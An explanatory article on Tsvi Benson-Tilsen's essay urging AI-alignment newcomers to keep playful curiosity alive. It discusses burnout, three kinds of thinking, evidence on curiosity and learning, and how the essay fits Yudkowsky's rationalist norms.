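# "Please don't throw your mind away": Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on curiosity in research

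## What does the essay say, and to whom?

"Please don't throw your mind away" is an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who was then researching AI alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He posted it on 15 February 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that also became a main venue for discussing the dangers of AI. He argues that people who come to work on those dangers tend to suppress their curiosity, and that this harms both them and their work.

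Benson-Tilsen writes for newcomers to a loose social circle that worries about existential risk (the risk of events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future), and for the people who welcome them. Many newcomers arrive through effective altruism. Crary's hostile account, *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), describes it as a programme for rationalising charitable giving so that each person does the most good per unit of money or time, and traces it to two Oxford philosophers. Anyone who applies that standard to their time has to justify an hour spent wondering about octopuses.

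Benson-Tilsen was part of this circle. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he took a mathematics degree at the University of Chicago, went on leave from a doctoral programme in logic at Berkeley, and worked on the foundations of rational agency, including how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logical facts. He collaborated on "Logical Induction", a paper about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. In June 2017 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to study AI alignment. He spent seven years there, according to the description of a podcast interview, *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), so the essay dates from his time at the institute. He has since moved to research on raising human intelligence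 through genetics. On his page at the funding site Manifund, he still gives his purpose as reducing existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do.

The essay begins with a dialogue that takes up about half of it, followed by a short synopsis and a list of eighteen brief "highly theoretical justifications for having fun". It ends with an appendix of eight things that had caught the author's attention, including an odd wave in a rain gutter and the shape of damp patches on walls.

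### The octopus

The dialogue is between "Tsvi" and a newcomer called "Arrival". Benson-Tilsen presents it as the kind of conversation he has "pretty often", not as a transcript. He wrote both parts, so Arrival's replies are evidence only of what he expects newcomers to think.

Tsvi asks what has caught the newcomer's interest. The newcomer says machine learning, because other people seem to think that current methods might be on the final stretch to AGI, so it would be sensible to learn how they work. Tsvi finds this reasonable, though he doubts that AGI is very near, and he asks whether anything has struck the newcomer lately as simply fun. The newcomer mentions a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, and the two start guessing why it did so. Perhaps it was cleaning itself, as a cat does, though it hardly seemed to touch its own body. Perhaps it was displaying for a mate,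 or scaring off predators by looking like a large coordinated group, as early humans may have done by singing and dancing in unison. Tsvi points out that a single octopus would not get the benefit of size that a spread-out group of humans gets. The newcomer then mentions in passing a strong interest in animal behaviour, set aside for now to learn machine learning.

This remark worries Tsvi. In about a minute of idle talk, the newcomer has done a fair amount of thinking, proposing hypotheses and hearing an objection to one, and has then given up the subject that prompted it. Tsvi attributes this to backchaining, which means choosing what to do now by reasoning backwards from a distant goal. He grants that backchaining can be good, but he fears that the goals it produces will squash small curiosities, and that people who avoid putting energy into what has deeply caught their attention will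 lose whatever comes of following a natural urge to explore.

### A message that nobody states

The newcomer objects twice that nobody is telling anyone to throw their mind away. Tsvi partly agrees, conceding that most people in the circle would probably endorse what he is saying and might even call it obvious. But he thinks newcomers still get the message from what people pay attention to. For example, someone gives a newcomer the good advice to leave plenty of time for other pursuits, but becomes excited only when the newcomer describes a plan to stop AGI from destroying the world, and the newcomer learns from that excitement.

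Deference makes this worse. People who arrive ready to let others decide what they study, working through the textbooks somebody told them to read, watch closely for such signals. Benson-Tilsen suggests that some would perceive the message even if nobody were sending it. Feeling the urgency, they then rush through mathematics or blog posts on alignment. He includes himself, having noticed that when he feels energetic he tends to conclude that he should now sit down and think hard about alignment, without checking what he would like to do. He calls this a recipe for a rut.

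All of this is personal observation, and it is hard to check. People convey the message by how much enthusiasm they show, which leaves little record, and Tsvi allows that some people may hear it when nobody sent it. Tsvi also tells newcomers explicitly that the warning may not apply to them.

### What Benson-Tilsen takes from Strohl

Early in the conversation, Tsvi asks whether the newcomer has read "Logan's post on EA burnout", meaning Logan Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023), which had appeared a few weeks earlier. Strohl argues that effective altruists usually burn out because they spend a long time devoted to the values they think they should have and neglect the values they do have. Strohl uses "values" to mean the drives that actually move a person to choose one option over another.

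Strohl argues through an imagined case, told in the first person. Someone starts with eleven "True Values", including novelty, beauty, comfort, excitement, accuracy and the wellbeing of others. The person learns that a nuclear war, a pandemic or AI might kill everybody, and becomes frightened. Since no other value can survive human extinction, a new life strategy seems necessary, and over time the person adopts seven "Should Values", with impact at the top. Only the wellbeing of others and personal longevity appear on both lists. The person changes career, friends and hobbies to suit the new list, and gives up designing computer games because it satisfies novelty, beauty and excitement but does not save anyone. However, the new values do not supply motivation and the old ones are neglected, so the person gradually loses the ability to act at all. Strohl warns that recovery takes years.

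Several of the Should Values are near-copies of something on the first list, with impact replacing power and empiricism replacing accuracy. Benson-Tilsen argues that a similar substitution happens with thinking. He calls hard thinking that grows out of play a "highly convergent subgoal", meaning that it serves almost any aim a person might have, including preventing catastrophe. So someone who adopts that aim also acquires a dutiful reason to think hard, and this duty replaces the urge to think. This explains how people could lose the habit of playful thinking without noticing, since they go on doing something that looks much like it.

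Strohl's model has weaknesses that also apply to Benson-Tilsen's essay. The model rests on introspection and one invented case. In the comments on the LessWrong version, *My model of EA burnout*, one reader proposed a different cause, a mismatch between how responsible people feel and how much power they have, and Strohl then added a note that the model was incomplete. Another commenter reported about twenty conversations over five years, mostly with established effective altruists, many of whom said that burnout had wrecked at least a year of their lives. This suggests that the problem is real, but not which explanation is correct. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where another member reposted Strohl's essay, a reader disliked the label "True" because it could equally describe the things people do even though they cost more energy. The complaint partly applies to Benson-Tilsen too. He assumes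 that the curiosity is the person's own and the urgency comes from elsewhere, but a frightened newcomer might reasonably say that the fear is also their own.

A commenter on the forum copy of Benson-Tilsen's essay recommended Tyler Alterman's *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022) as a companion piece. Alterman, a former organiser in the effective altruism movement, describes giving up art for the cause, then taking up dancing and poetry again only to make himself more productive. He writes that he sank into a depression that lifted only after he came to value such things for their own sake.

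### Three kinds of thinking

After hearing about Strohl's two lists, the newcomer tries a summary: there is True thinking and Should thinking, and people do the worse one. Tsvi says this is close but puts two different things under "Should", and he ends up with three kinds of thinking.

*Urgent fake thinking* is activity that looks like thinking and is driven by urgency. By Tsvi's definition, a person doing it takes in little information, notices no contradictions, works out no consequences of their beliefs, looks for no new hypotheses or concepts, and makes no predictions that could fail. His example is answering rehearsed questions with equally rehearsed arguments from a blog post.

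*Urgent real thinking* means starting from how one wants the world to go and working out how to bring that about. It includes reasoning both backwards from the goal and forwards from the present. If someone asks what scientific understanding a subgoal would require and then does that science, even for years, all of it is urgent real thinking, because at each step the person can see how the work should help.

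*Playful thinking* needs no such justification. Tsvi admits that he cannot define it well and knows it only as something he encounters. His best attempt is "the thoughts that are led to exuberantly play themselves out", in their own time. He says the newcomer already knows it from childhood and was probably doing it a few minutes ago with the octopus. It can be demanding, and he also calls it "serious play". He distinguishes it from being "nerdsniped", which means having one's attention captured by a clever puzzle somebody else crafted. The things he has in mind are less polished and more permanent, such as Euclidean space, the invention of words or the growth of an embryo.

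The second and third kinds can involve the same subject matter. A student who learns linear algebra because alignment researchers use it is doing urgent real thinking. The same student is playing if he or she later wonders why a determinant should have anything to do with volume and keeps thinking about it after finishing the exercise.

Two claims connect the three kinds of thinking. Urgent thinking tends to become fake, and even urgent real thinking tends to crowd out play. Tsvi says these tendencies are linked but doesn't say how. One plausible reading is that play supplies new questions and observations, so a person who stops playing has less and less to think urgently about and falls back on rehearsal. Both claims describe tendencies, so a researcher who thinks urgently and well for years would not refute either.

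Benson-Tilsen asks people to "not not also do non-Urgent thinking", meaning that they should leave room for it alongside urgent work. Someone who catches themselves doodling over a textbook, for example, should not stop merely because the next page is so pressing. When the newcomer asks whether he is recommending that people follow their passion and forget about specific goals, he answers, "No, that's not it." Asked whether a person who took the advice would just goof off a lot, he says he has nothing against diving in deep or going fast. He also ends his list of justifications by calling intensity in the face of existential risk appropriate. He leaves the reader to decide how much time play should get and what to do when a deadline competes with it. The answer presumably depends on how soon one expects AGI, and Benson-Tilsen expects it later than most people around him.

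Most of the essay's justifications for play concern how it improves understanding and the choice of problems, but the first, which Benson-Tilsen calls central, is simply that life goes worse without it. He also warns against the newcomer's cheerful conclusion, near the end of the dialogue, that one should have fun with mathematics *because* it helps one learn.

### A heavy box

When the newcomer asks for an example of playful thinking, Tsvi groans that he ought to write it up as a blog post. The appendix gives examples that the conversation leaves out. One of them, "Groups, but without closure", illustrates playful thinking well because it removes one part of a standard definition.

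In the version Benson-Tilsen uses, a group is a set of transformations with three properties. It contains an identity, which changes nothing, and every transformation in it has an inverse that undoes it. Doing one transformation in the set after another always gives a transformation that is also in the set, which mathematicians call closure. For example, the rotations of a square by multiples of 90 degrees form a group. Turning the square by 90 degrees and then by 180 is the same as turning it by 270, which is also in the set.

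Benson-Tilsen first asks what happens without the identity, and finds that mathematicians have already named the results of tweaks like that. So he tries dropping closure. This seems impossible at first, since doing two transformations in a row is surely also a transformation. Then he thinks of moving a heavy box. Leaving it alone is the identity, and he can undo moving it ten feet northwest by moving it ten feet southeast. But if he gets too tired after a mile, he may be able to make either of two moves but not both in a row, so closure fails.

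Each move is an arrow *v* on the map, and it is allowed only if its length |*v*| is at most 1 mile. The null move has length 0, so it is allowed. The reverse of any move, −*v*, has the same length as *v*, so every allowed move has an allowed inverse. If *v* is one mile northwest, doing it twice gives 2*v*, which is two miles long and therefore forbidden. But two half-mile moves northwest make an allowed one-mile move. The set therefore has an identity and inverses, but combining two allowed moves doesn't always give an allowed move.

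Benson-Tilsen calls this "almost a group" and asks what such things look like, what can happen in them that cannot happen in a group, and whether there is a neat classification. A little more play gives one answer to the second question: bracketing can matter, which it never does in a group. Suppose the moves are a mile southeast, a mile northwest and another mile northwest. Combining the first two cancels them and leaves one permitted mile northwest, but combining the last two first gives a forbidden two miles, so the calculation stops. The arrows also don't show tiredness. If it builds up over the whole day, a man who has just carried the box a mile cannot carry it back, so the inverses are in doubt as well.

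Benson-Tilsen doesn't pursue any of this. He points the reader to the existing field of approximate groups, which studies sets whose elements can combine to give results outside the set, but only to a limited extent. He then moves on to wet walls. He never suggests that the box is relevant to AI.

### The requests

In the synopsis, Benson-Tilsen says that the mind wants to play, and that to stop it from playing is to throw it away. He asks readers not to do this, not to tell others to do it, and not to hint, through "oblique comments and body-language", that somebody should not have poured energy into something whose benefit the readers cannot see. The last request is the hardest to grant, as he recognizes, because people who want to coordinate against a common danger have to be able to tell each other that some work matters more than other work. He asks how to deal with this conflict but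 offers no answer.

For readers who no longer know how to let their minds play, Benson-Tilsen suggests taking a long walk, without looking at electronics or having managerial duties, and staring at objects with no particular goal. If something stands out as anomalous, beautiful, or just interesting, they can keep staring for as long as they like. He sometimes notices his surroundings change from hazy and dull to sharp, and he suggests that anyone who feels such a shift remember it and check later whether their more serious work ever has the same quality.

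## Why would playful thinking make research better?

Benson-Tilsen lists his eighteen justifications in no obvious order and without evidence. Three are mainly claims about value: that life goes worse without play, that people come closer to excellence (*aretē*) when they do what attracts their own minds, and that it is right to be intense about existential risk. Another is an argument against demanding explicit reasons for everything one does. The remaining fourteen are empirical claims that play improves a person's understanding, choice of problems, independence from the group or willingness to think hard, and any of them could be false.

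The claim that life goes worse without play doesn't depend on the other claims. Anyone who thinks a researcher's life matters has some reason to let the researcher play, even if it doesn't improve the research. But a newcomer who expects everyone to die within a few years might give up some enjoyment to prevent it. The empirical claims matter most to that newcomer, because if they are true, the sacrifice also makes the research worse.

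### Understanding

According to Benson-Tilsen, playing with an idea puts it into a form that combines more easily with other ideas. It also "indexes" the idea more thoroughly, so that it comes to mind when it would help. And play leaves a person with open questions. He describes a question as "a record of a struggle to deal with some context", so he doubts that people can acquire good questions just by trying to.

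His example is the dozen problems that the physicist Richard Feynman carried around with him. In "Ten Lessons I Wish I Had Been Taught" (1997), the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota passed on Feynman's advice to keep a dozen favourite problems in mind, mostly dormant, and try every new trick or result on each of them. This plausibly works, but it doesn't require play, because a researcher could choose all twelve by working backwards from a goal.

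In the dialogue, the newcomer objects that play sounds inefficient. Experienced people say that linear algebra and probability theory are useful for alignment, and the newcomer thinks concentrating on them should be a faster way to learn them. Tsvi replies that even someone who only wants to get through a list of topics quickly needs some play. He likes to stare at a mathematical object until it reaches something like "semantic satiation", where a word repeated many times starts to sound like noise. Once the object looks strange, he can change part of it, turn it upside down, combine it with something else, or ask why it has to be the way it is. He thinks he learns the idea more thoroughly this way than by aiming to do the textbook exercises.

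In a good example from the appendix, Benson-Tilsen lists four conditions that each pick out the circles among smooth closed curves in the plane. Roughly, the conditions are that all the points are the same distance from some centre, that the curve bends equally everywhere, that it encloses the largest possible area for its length, and that rotations carry it onto itself. He then asks what happens on other surfaces.

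On a cylinder, a curve can meet some of the conditions for a circle without meeting the others. A ring around the cylinder's waist bends equally everywhere, since an ant walking along it never has to turn left or right, and rotating the cylinder carries the ring onto itself. But no point on the surface is equally far from every point of the ring, and the ring doesn't enclose any patch of the surface. A student who notices this learns that the ordinary idea of a circle combines several ideas, which exercises on the equation of a circle would not usually teach.

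The newcomer, still doubtful, asks whether it would be better to understand many things fairly well and so find out sooner where the field stands. Tsvi compares that approach to writing a program with only the commands one already knows, repeating clumsy tricks that are hard to understand or change later. It is quick at first, but the programmer later has to rewrite much of the code. He says playing with ideas is like learning the right commands and dividing the code into reusable parts.

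The comparison with tidying code supports thoroughness rather than play. Programmers who tidy their code can usually say how it will help, so by Benson-Tilsen's definitions they are doing urgent real thinking. They also know not to bother tidying code that is about to be deleted, whereas a newcomer can't yet tell which topics will matter. The circle makes a better case for play, because it is hard to see how anyone could have planned to learn what it teaches.

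### Curiosity and memory

The closest laboratory evidence concerns memory for facts. Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath (2014), in *States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit*, asked about twenty volunteers to rate their curiosity about trivia questions. The researchers picked 56 questions that had made each person curious and 56 that had not, leaving out any whose answers the person was sure of. The volunteers then saw their questions again while lying in a brain scanner. They waited 14 seconds for each answer, and during the wait they saw a photograph of an unrelated face.

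About an hour later, the volunteers recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been curious about and 54.1% of the others. They were also slightly better at recognising faces they had seen while curious, scoring 42.4% against 38.2% after a correction for false alarms. A second group, tested a day later, recalled 45.9% of the answers they had been curious about and 28.1% of the others, but the advantage for faces held only for those they recognised confidently. *Curiosity satisfaction increases event-related potentials sensitive to reward* (2024) reports a similar gap for answers among 22 volunteers, 53% against 37%.

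People seem to remember better what they were curious about, but this is quite different from Benson-Tilsen's claim. The volunteers were curious for a few seconds about puzzles someone else had written, which is closer to nerdsniping than to play. Remembering an answer is also much less than understanding a subject. Gruber and colleagues acknowledge that trivia may only weakly approximate a person's own interests, though they think this means their results underestimate the effect of curiosity.

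The researchers also could not assign curiosity at random, so it may not be what improved people's memory. Someone may be curious about a question because they already know a little about the subject, and that knowledge would make the answer easier to remember. Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr (2026), in *Curiosity in younger and older adults*, tested 160 people after a week's delay. They found that curiosity did not predict recall once they accounted for how confident people had been in their guesses and how satisfying they found the answers. Satisfaction did predict recall. However, curiosity and confidence overlapped in their data, and they cite a study of 1,495 people in which curiosity still made a separate difference.

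The small effect on faces suggested that curiosity about one thing helps people learn whatever else they meet at the time. That would be more useful to the newcomer, because a few minutes with the octopus might then help with the linear algebra. Keller, Salvi and colleagues, including Gruber, tested this with school facts instead of faces in *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (2024). In three versions of the task, 239 people saw an unrelated fact from science, history or English shortly before or after the answer to a trivia question, and then took a surprise multiple-choice test.

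In every version, people did worse on the facts that accompanied the more intriguing questions, by roughly four or five percentage points. Keller and colleagues suggest that the question and the fact competed for the same mental resources. So curiosity can be the distraction that the newcomer fears, at least over a few seconds. The researchers think a longer spell of curiosity, followed by a pause, might work differently, but they did not test it. None of these experiments followed anyone through months of study, the timescale that matters for research.

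### Choosing problems

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people's senses of taste, fun and elegance contain information, which neither they nor their advisers could state, about what is worth thinking about. He compares this to a programmer's feeling for beautiful code. He says play also exercises the ability to set up problems and to tell which ones are interesting. People who study whatever others recommend hardly use this ability, he says, and they need it most in a "pre-paradigm" field, where researchers have not yet agreed on methods or on what would count as a solution.

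But the programmer developed that taste over years of dealing with bugs. A newcomer to alignment has no such experience, and even experienced people get little feedback in a field without settled methods. Taste may therefore be least reliable where Benson-Tilsen most wants to use it. He could answer that expert advice suffers from the same lack of feedback, and I think he would be right. That supports spreading researchers across many problems, but it doesn't give any particular newcomer a reason to trust their own taste.

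*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied what happens when established scientists get more freedom to explore. It compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research. The charity tolerated early failure and let its scientists change direction, while the government grants had shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance. The charity's scientists produced more flops, but by the paper's preferred estimate, the charity's funding also led them to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations.

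Unlike the trivia experiments, this is evidence about real research over many years. But the charity picks people it expects to do well, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Its support also brings prestige and secure money. And a scientist with complete freedom might use it all to follow a carefully reasoned plan, which Benson-Tilsen would not call play.

Feynman told the best-known story in favour of play. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls feeling burnt out at Cornell University after the Second World War and deciding to play with physics again, whether or not it was important. When somebody in the cafeteria threw a plate into the air, he noticed that it wobbled and spun at different rates, and he worked out the motion for fun. He says this led him to think about how electrons move, and soon back to the work in quantum electrodynamics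 that later won him a share of a Nobel Prize.

People retell Feynman's story because it ended well. Physicists who played with similar problems and got nowhere rarely write popular memoirs, so few people hear about them. Finding out whether play helps would require comparing how often playful and dutiful physicists succeed. Even if dutiful physicists did great work more often, say three in every thousand compared with two in every thousand playful ones, there would still be stories like Feynman's. He had also worked on related problems before the war and might have gone back to them anyway. The details of his account are unreliable too. He remembered the plate spinning twice as fast as it wobbled, but a thin disc with a slight wobble actually wobbles twice as fast as it spins.

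### Independence

Benson-Tilsen argues that when people follow their own sense of fun, they have thoughts that others are not having, which improves humanity's "portfolio of computations". If ten researchers work through the same reading list, the tenth probably adds little. But the argument depends on people having different tastes, and those who gather on the same forum may well enjoy the same things.

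He also thinks that fun protects people from "brain worms / egregores / systems of deference", meaning ideas and groups that take over people's judgement. He thinks a group that punishes play probably won't achieve much, because it cuts off the creativity that solves new problems. It may look powerful merely because so many people have joined it.

In *Playfulness Versus Epistemic Traps*, the philosopher Nguyen (2022) explains in more detail how such protection could work. An epistemic trap is a belief system that leads honest inquiry to bad results and so keeps people inside it. In an echo chamber, for example, members learn to distrust all outsiders, and if the leader has predicted that outsiders will attack, every criticism seems to prove the leader right. Another kind of trap makes whole areas of life seem worthless. Nguyen imagines a businessperson who cares only about money and so never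 spends time on anything that might change that attitude. A newcomer who values only reducing existential risk could get stuck the same way.

People who want the truth usually investigate the most plausible alternatives first, but they judge plausibility by their existing beliefs, which a trap has already distorted. Someone who explores an idea because it is funny, elegant or bizarre doesn't need to find it plausible first. Nguyen compares a belief system to a boat. An open-minded person inspects one plank at a time while standing on the others, whereas a playful person jumps into a different boat to see what it is like. He has noticed that students who reject a strange theory when he presents it as possibly true will try it out when he presents it as fun.

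Nguyen doubts that people who scheduled random exploration for the sake of truth would carefully explore a position they find absurd unless they enjoyed it. He concedes that play can also lead someone into a new trap, and says it helps those who can tell which of two belief systems is better once they have examined both properly. Play also leads people to explore only what they enjoy, so he recommends having other motives for exploring as well, such as empathy.

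Nguyen's argument is philosophical, and nobody appears to have tested it. His subject is also narrower than Benson-Tilsen's. He defines intellectual playfulness as trying on other perspectives for fun. People can do this without doing mathematics, and vice versa. A researcher could play with circles on cylinders for years without questioning what their friends believe about AI. Nguyen's argument would apply if that researcher spent an evening looking at the world, for fun, as someone who thinks AI is harmless.

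### Effort and time

Benson-Tilsen warns that interrupting playful thinking causes "learned helplessness", psychologists' term for giving up after repeatedly finding that effort makes no difference. He asks the reader to imagine knocking over a toddler's blocks whenever the stack reaches three. He also expects play to come more readily to people who regularly make room for it. This is plausible, and an experimenter could test it by interrupting some people's play and not others', but he cites no such test.

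He also calls play a long-term investment in deep understanding. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much time it takes, how much it helps and how long the researcher has. He gives no figures, so the following calculation uses made-up numbers for illustration.

Suppose that a researcher who never plays produces one unit of work a year. A playful colleague gives up a share *s* of working time, and in return becomes more productive each year by a fraction *r* of the starting level. After *t* years the colleague is producing (1 − *s*)(1 + *rt*) units a year. Adding this up over *T* years gives a total of (1 − *s*)(*T* + *rT*²/2), compared with *T* for the researcher who never plays. The two totals are equal when

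*T* = 2*s* / (*r*(1 − *s*)).

If play takes a fifth of working time (*s* = 0.2) and adds 10% a year (*r* = 0.1), the colleague breaks even after 5 years. Yearly output catches up after two and a half years, and making up the earlier shortfall takes another two and a half. If play adds only 2% a year, breaking even takes 25 years. Nobody has measured *r*, which must count only the gain beyond what the same hours of ordinary study would have brought.

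Benson-Tilsen replies that many people are far from exerting themselves fully, so they needn't trade play against work. They could exert themselves more if they had more activities worth the effort. If play displaces only 5% of work (*s* = 0.05) and still adds 10% a year, the break-even time falls to about one year. But some people stop short of full exertion because they are tired, and an hour of hard playful thinking may use up the same concentration as an hour of hard work.

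Forecasts vary widely on how long researchers have. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg (November 2026) reported in "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". By minimal AGI, Legg means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), "AI researchers debate what we should do next", the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Both forecasts could be right, because minimal AGI could exist for years before machines took over all human work.

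A researcher who started playing in December 2026 and gave up a fifth of their working time would be about 16% behind in total output at the end of 2027, but about 32% ahead by the end of 2039. One who gave up only 5% would be roughly level at the end of 2027. So for someone who expects research to stop mattering once minimal AGI arrives, the case for play as an investment depends almost entirely on whether it displaces as little as 5% of working time. For someone who expects to be useful until full automation, play would still increase total output even if it displaced a fifth.

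## Does the essay agree with rationalist norms on curiosity?

The LessWrong team welcomed the essay partly because they hoped for more playful posts. But most of the forum's ideas about good reasoning come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. It is less obvious that his ideas leave room for play. He set them out in hundreds of short essays, mostly between 2006 and 2009. People who try to live by these ideas usually call themselves rationalists.

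### Three reasons to want the truth

Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality" (2006) begins with curiosity and ranks "a burning itch to know" above a solemn vow to pursue truth. In "Why Truth?", he describes three motives for seeking truth, each of which leads people to prioritize questions differently.

Someone with a practical goal ranks questions by how much the answers could change their choices, how much those choices matter, and how likely they are to find an answer that changes a choice. A person who wants chocolate milk should find out whether the local grocery has any before walking there. By this standard the octopus video is worthless, because the newcomer will study machine learning tomorrow whether the octopus was cleaning itself or courting. Someone who considers truth-seeking a duty ranks questions by their ideals about which truths are important. A curious person follows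 what intrigues them, and may prefer a harder question just because it is more fun.

Yudkowsky thinks rationalists need all three motives, but he calls curiosity the "most foundational". He is most suspicious of duty, because people can learn bad habits of thought as duties and then, when they get something wrong, insist that they behaved properly. In *The Meditation on Curiosity*, he adds that duty makes people stop too early. Someone who feels obliged to question a belief wants to have investigated it rather than to investigate it. After answering a few objections, they feel they have done their duty and keep the belief.

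Urgent fake thinking is very close to the rehearsal Yudkowsky is wary of when he tells dutiful readers to ask themselves whether they are only going over evidence they already know. But Yudkowsky's dutiful thinker is protecting a belief, while Benson-Tilsen's newcomer may have no settled view to protect and rehearses because there seems to be no time for anything else.

For people who investigate only out of duty, Yudkowsky recommends a rule from probability theory. A person's current confidence in a belief must equal the average of the confidence levels they might have after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher is 70% confident in a plan and 90% sure that the next objection will be weak, which would raise their confidence to 72%. If the objection is strong, their confidence must then fall to 52%, because 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 52 = 70. A researcher who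 can't imagine any objection lowering their confidence that much isn't really investigating. Yudkowsky hopes that the chance of a shift in either direction will make even a dutiful inquiry interesting.

### Curiosity that wants an answer

Benson-Tilsen and Yudkowsky both favor choosing questions out of interest, but Yudkowsky also writes that "there is no curiosity that does not want an answer". In his account, curiosity ends when ignorance does. Playful thinking often starts with something the person already understands. When Benson-Tilsen dropped closure from the definition of a group, he ended up with more questions. He presumably wanted answers, so the two accounts are compatible if play produces questions and curiosity leads people to pursue them. But Benson-Tilsen doesn't think the play has failed if nobody pursues them.

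Yudkowsky would worry about this. He warns that pure curiosity "may not linger too long on verifying its answers" once the mystery has gone. He points out that people were curious long before science existed, and that stories about gods and heroes satisfied them. Practical use provides a test that curiosity lacks, because if an aeroplane falls out of the sky, its designer has made a mistake.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't discuss this problem, but his appendix contains a good test case. Walking in heavy rain, he notices a wave in a gutter that hooks away from the kerb, while the wakes around it bend to follow the current. These hooked waves always come just after a divot in the concrete. One would expect the current to sweep the hook back, so blocking part of the current should make the hook stick out more. But when he puts his foot in the gutter just upstream of the divot, the wave straightens.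 He wonders whether the water piles up to form the hook, but doesn't investigate further.

He did test one guess, with an easy experiment that nobody needed, and it failed. He then left his next guess untested, much as Yudkowsky would have predicted. How much this matters depends on the subject. In mathematics, a counterexample can settle a question within minutes. In alignment, a plan for controlling a very capable AI might look sound until someone builds the AI, when it may be too late to discover a flaw. Purposeful researchers face this difficulty as much as playful ones. Benson-Tilsen recommends urgent real thinking alongside play, and a researcher could use that thinking to test ideas that came from play, but he never tells the reader to do so.

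Yudkowsky (2007), in *Purpose and Pragmatism*, is harsher about idle questions. His example is the puzzle of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Someone who needs to know whether the tree will set off landmines has no reason to argue about the word "sound". He says people get stuck in that argument only when they are curious about something with no practical use and no predictive consequences, and he suspects them of losing track of their purposes.

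The question about the octopus passes this test even though it is useless to the newcomer. If the swirling is a courtship display, octopuses should do it more often near a possible mate. Benson-Tilsen's question about what can happen in something that is "almost a group" also passes, though an argument over whether to call it a group would not.

### Something to protect

Yudkowsky makes the strongest case against purposeless thinking in *Something to Protect* (2008), where he argues that rationality must have "a purpose other than itself". He asks the reader to choose between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500, with a 10% chance of saving nobody. Many people prefer certainty, and some think that preferring it is what rationality means. But if a parent knows that their daughter is one of the 500, but not which one, the certain option gives her an 80% chance of living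 and the gamble gives her 90%. A parent who cares more about her than about being rational will notice this and may conclude that they had the wrong idea of rationality, while someone who cares mainly about being rational has less reason to change their mind. Yudkowsky says he was only an above-average rationalist until he had something terribly important to do.

The last of Yudkowsky's twelve virtues, which he leaves nameless, sounds similar but is less demanding. He quotes the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that every parry must also be part of the movement that cuts the enemy. Yudkowsky likewise wants every step of reasoning to carry through to the correct answer. Somebody guessing about an octopus can have that aim without serving a cause.

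Even *Something to Protect* gives little support to the newcomer who drops animal behaviour out of duty. Yudkowsky makes fun of people who choose an altruistic cause the way they would choose curtains, and says that anyone who goes looking for a good cause will find only a cliché. A newcomer who has adopted the Should Values of the people around them may have nothing to protect in his sense. He also says that adept rationalists must enjoy truth, as composers must like music, and ends by telling readers to appreciate the beauty of rationality "for its own sake".

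The two norms would still conflict if people worked for a purpose during the day and played in the evening. That schedule roughly fits Benson-Tilsen's request that people leave room for play alongside urgent work. But Yudkowsky wants people to "strictly subordinate" the aesthetics of rationality to their cause, so the number of free evenings would also depend on what the cause requires. Benson-Tilsen also wants play and serious work to inform each other, which they can't do if people keep them entirely apart.

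Under a better compromise, the cause would determine when researchers play but not what they explore. A researcher could cancel a play session because of an emergency without having to justify the subject of their play in other weeks. This works as long as emergencies are rare, but Benson-Tilsen is writing for people who think every week is an emergency.

### Signposts

Benson-Tilsen gives eighteen justifications for an activity that he says needs none, and he is aware of the problem. When the newcomer promises to have more fun with mathematics because it seems useful, he says "Ack" and explains that talk of usefulness is only a *signpost*, a reason meant to direct someone from one state of mind to another. It has to be put in terms that make sense in the state they are leaving. People who judge everything by its effect on existential risk will listen to the claim that fun helps them learn.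 But once they are having fun, that shouldn't be their reason to continue, just as a six-year-old, he points out, isn't playing to reduce existential risk.

The newcomer asks how to try to have fun without trying to have fun. Yudkowsky faces the same problem with curiosity, and says that people can no more will themselves to be curious than they can will a cold foot to feel warm. They can put on a sock, though, and both writers recommend similarly indirect methods. Yudkowsky tells people to watch for sparks of real interest during dutiful work and to nurture them. Benson-Tilsen suggests meditating by doing nothing, or doing the opposite of what one did at school, where pupils learn to pretend that stupid activities are fun.

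If a newcomer starts playing because it should improve their research, and a year later it hasn't, they lose their original reason to play. To continue, they need a different reason, such as Benson-Tilsen's claim that life goes worse without play. Nobody has measured how much play helps research, so promising a newcomer that it will help goes beyond the evidence.

There is some evidence that a reason can help people start an activity and then get in the way. Fishbach and Choi (2012), in *When thinking about goals undermines goal pursuit*, report that people who attended to what an activity would achieve had stronger intentions to do it but persisted less once they started. The researchers think that attending to the goal makes an activity seem more valuable but feel less pleasant, and that the feeling matters mainly during the activity itself. This fits using a reason as a signpost, which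 someone reads before setting off and then stops looking at. However, Fishbach and Choi studied treadmill exercise, origami, flossing and yoga, which are not much like thinking hard about a mathematical object, and giving up sooner is different from thinking less well.

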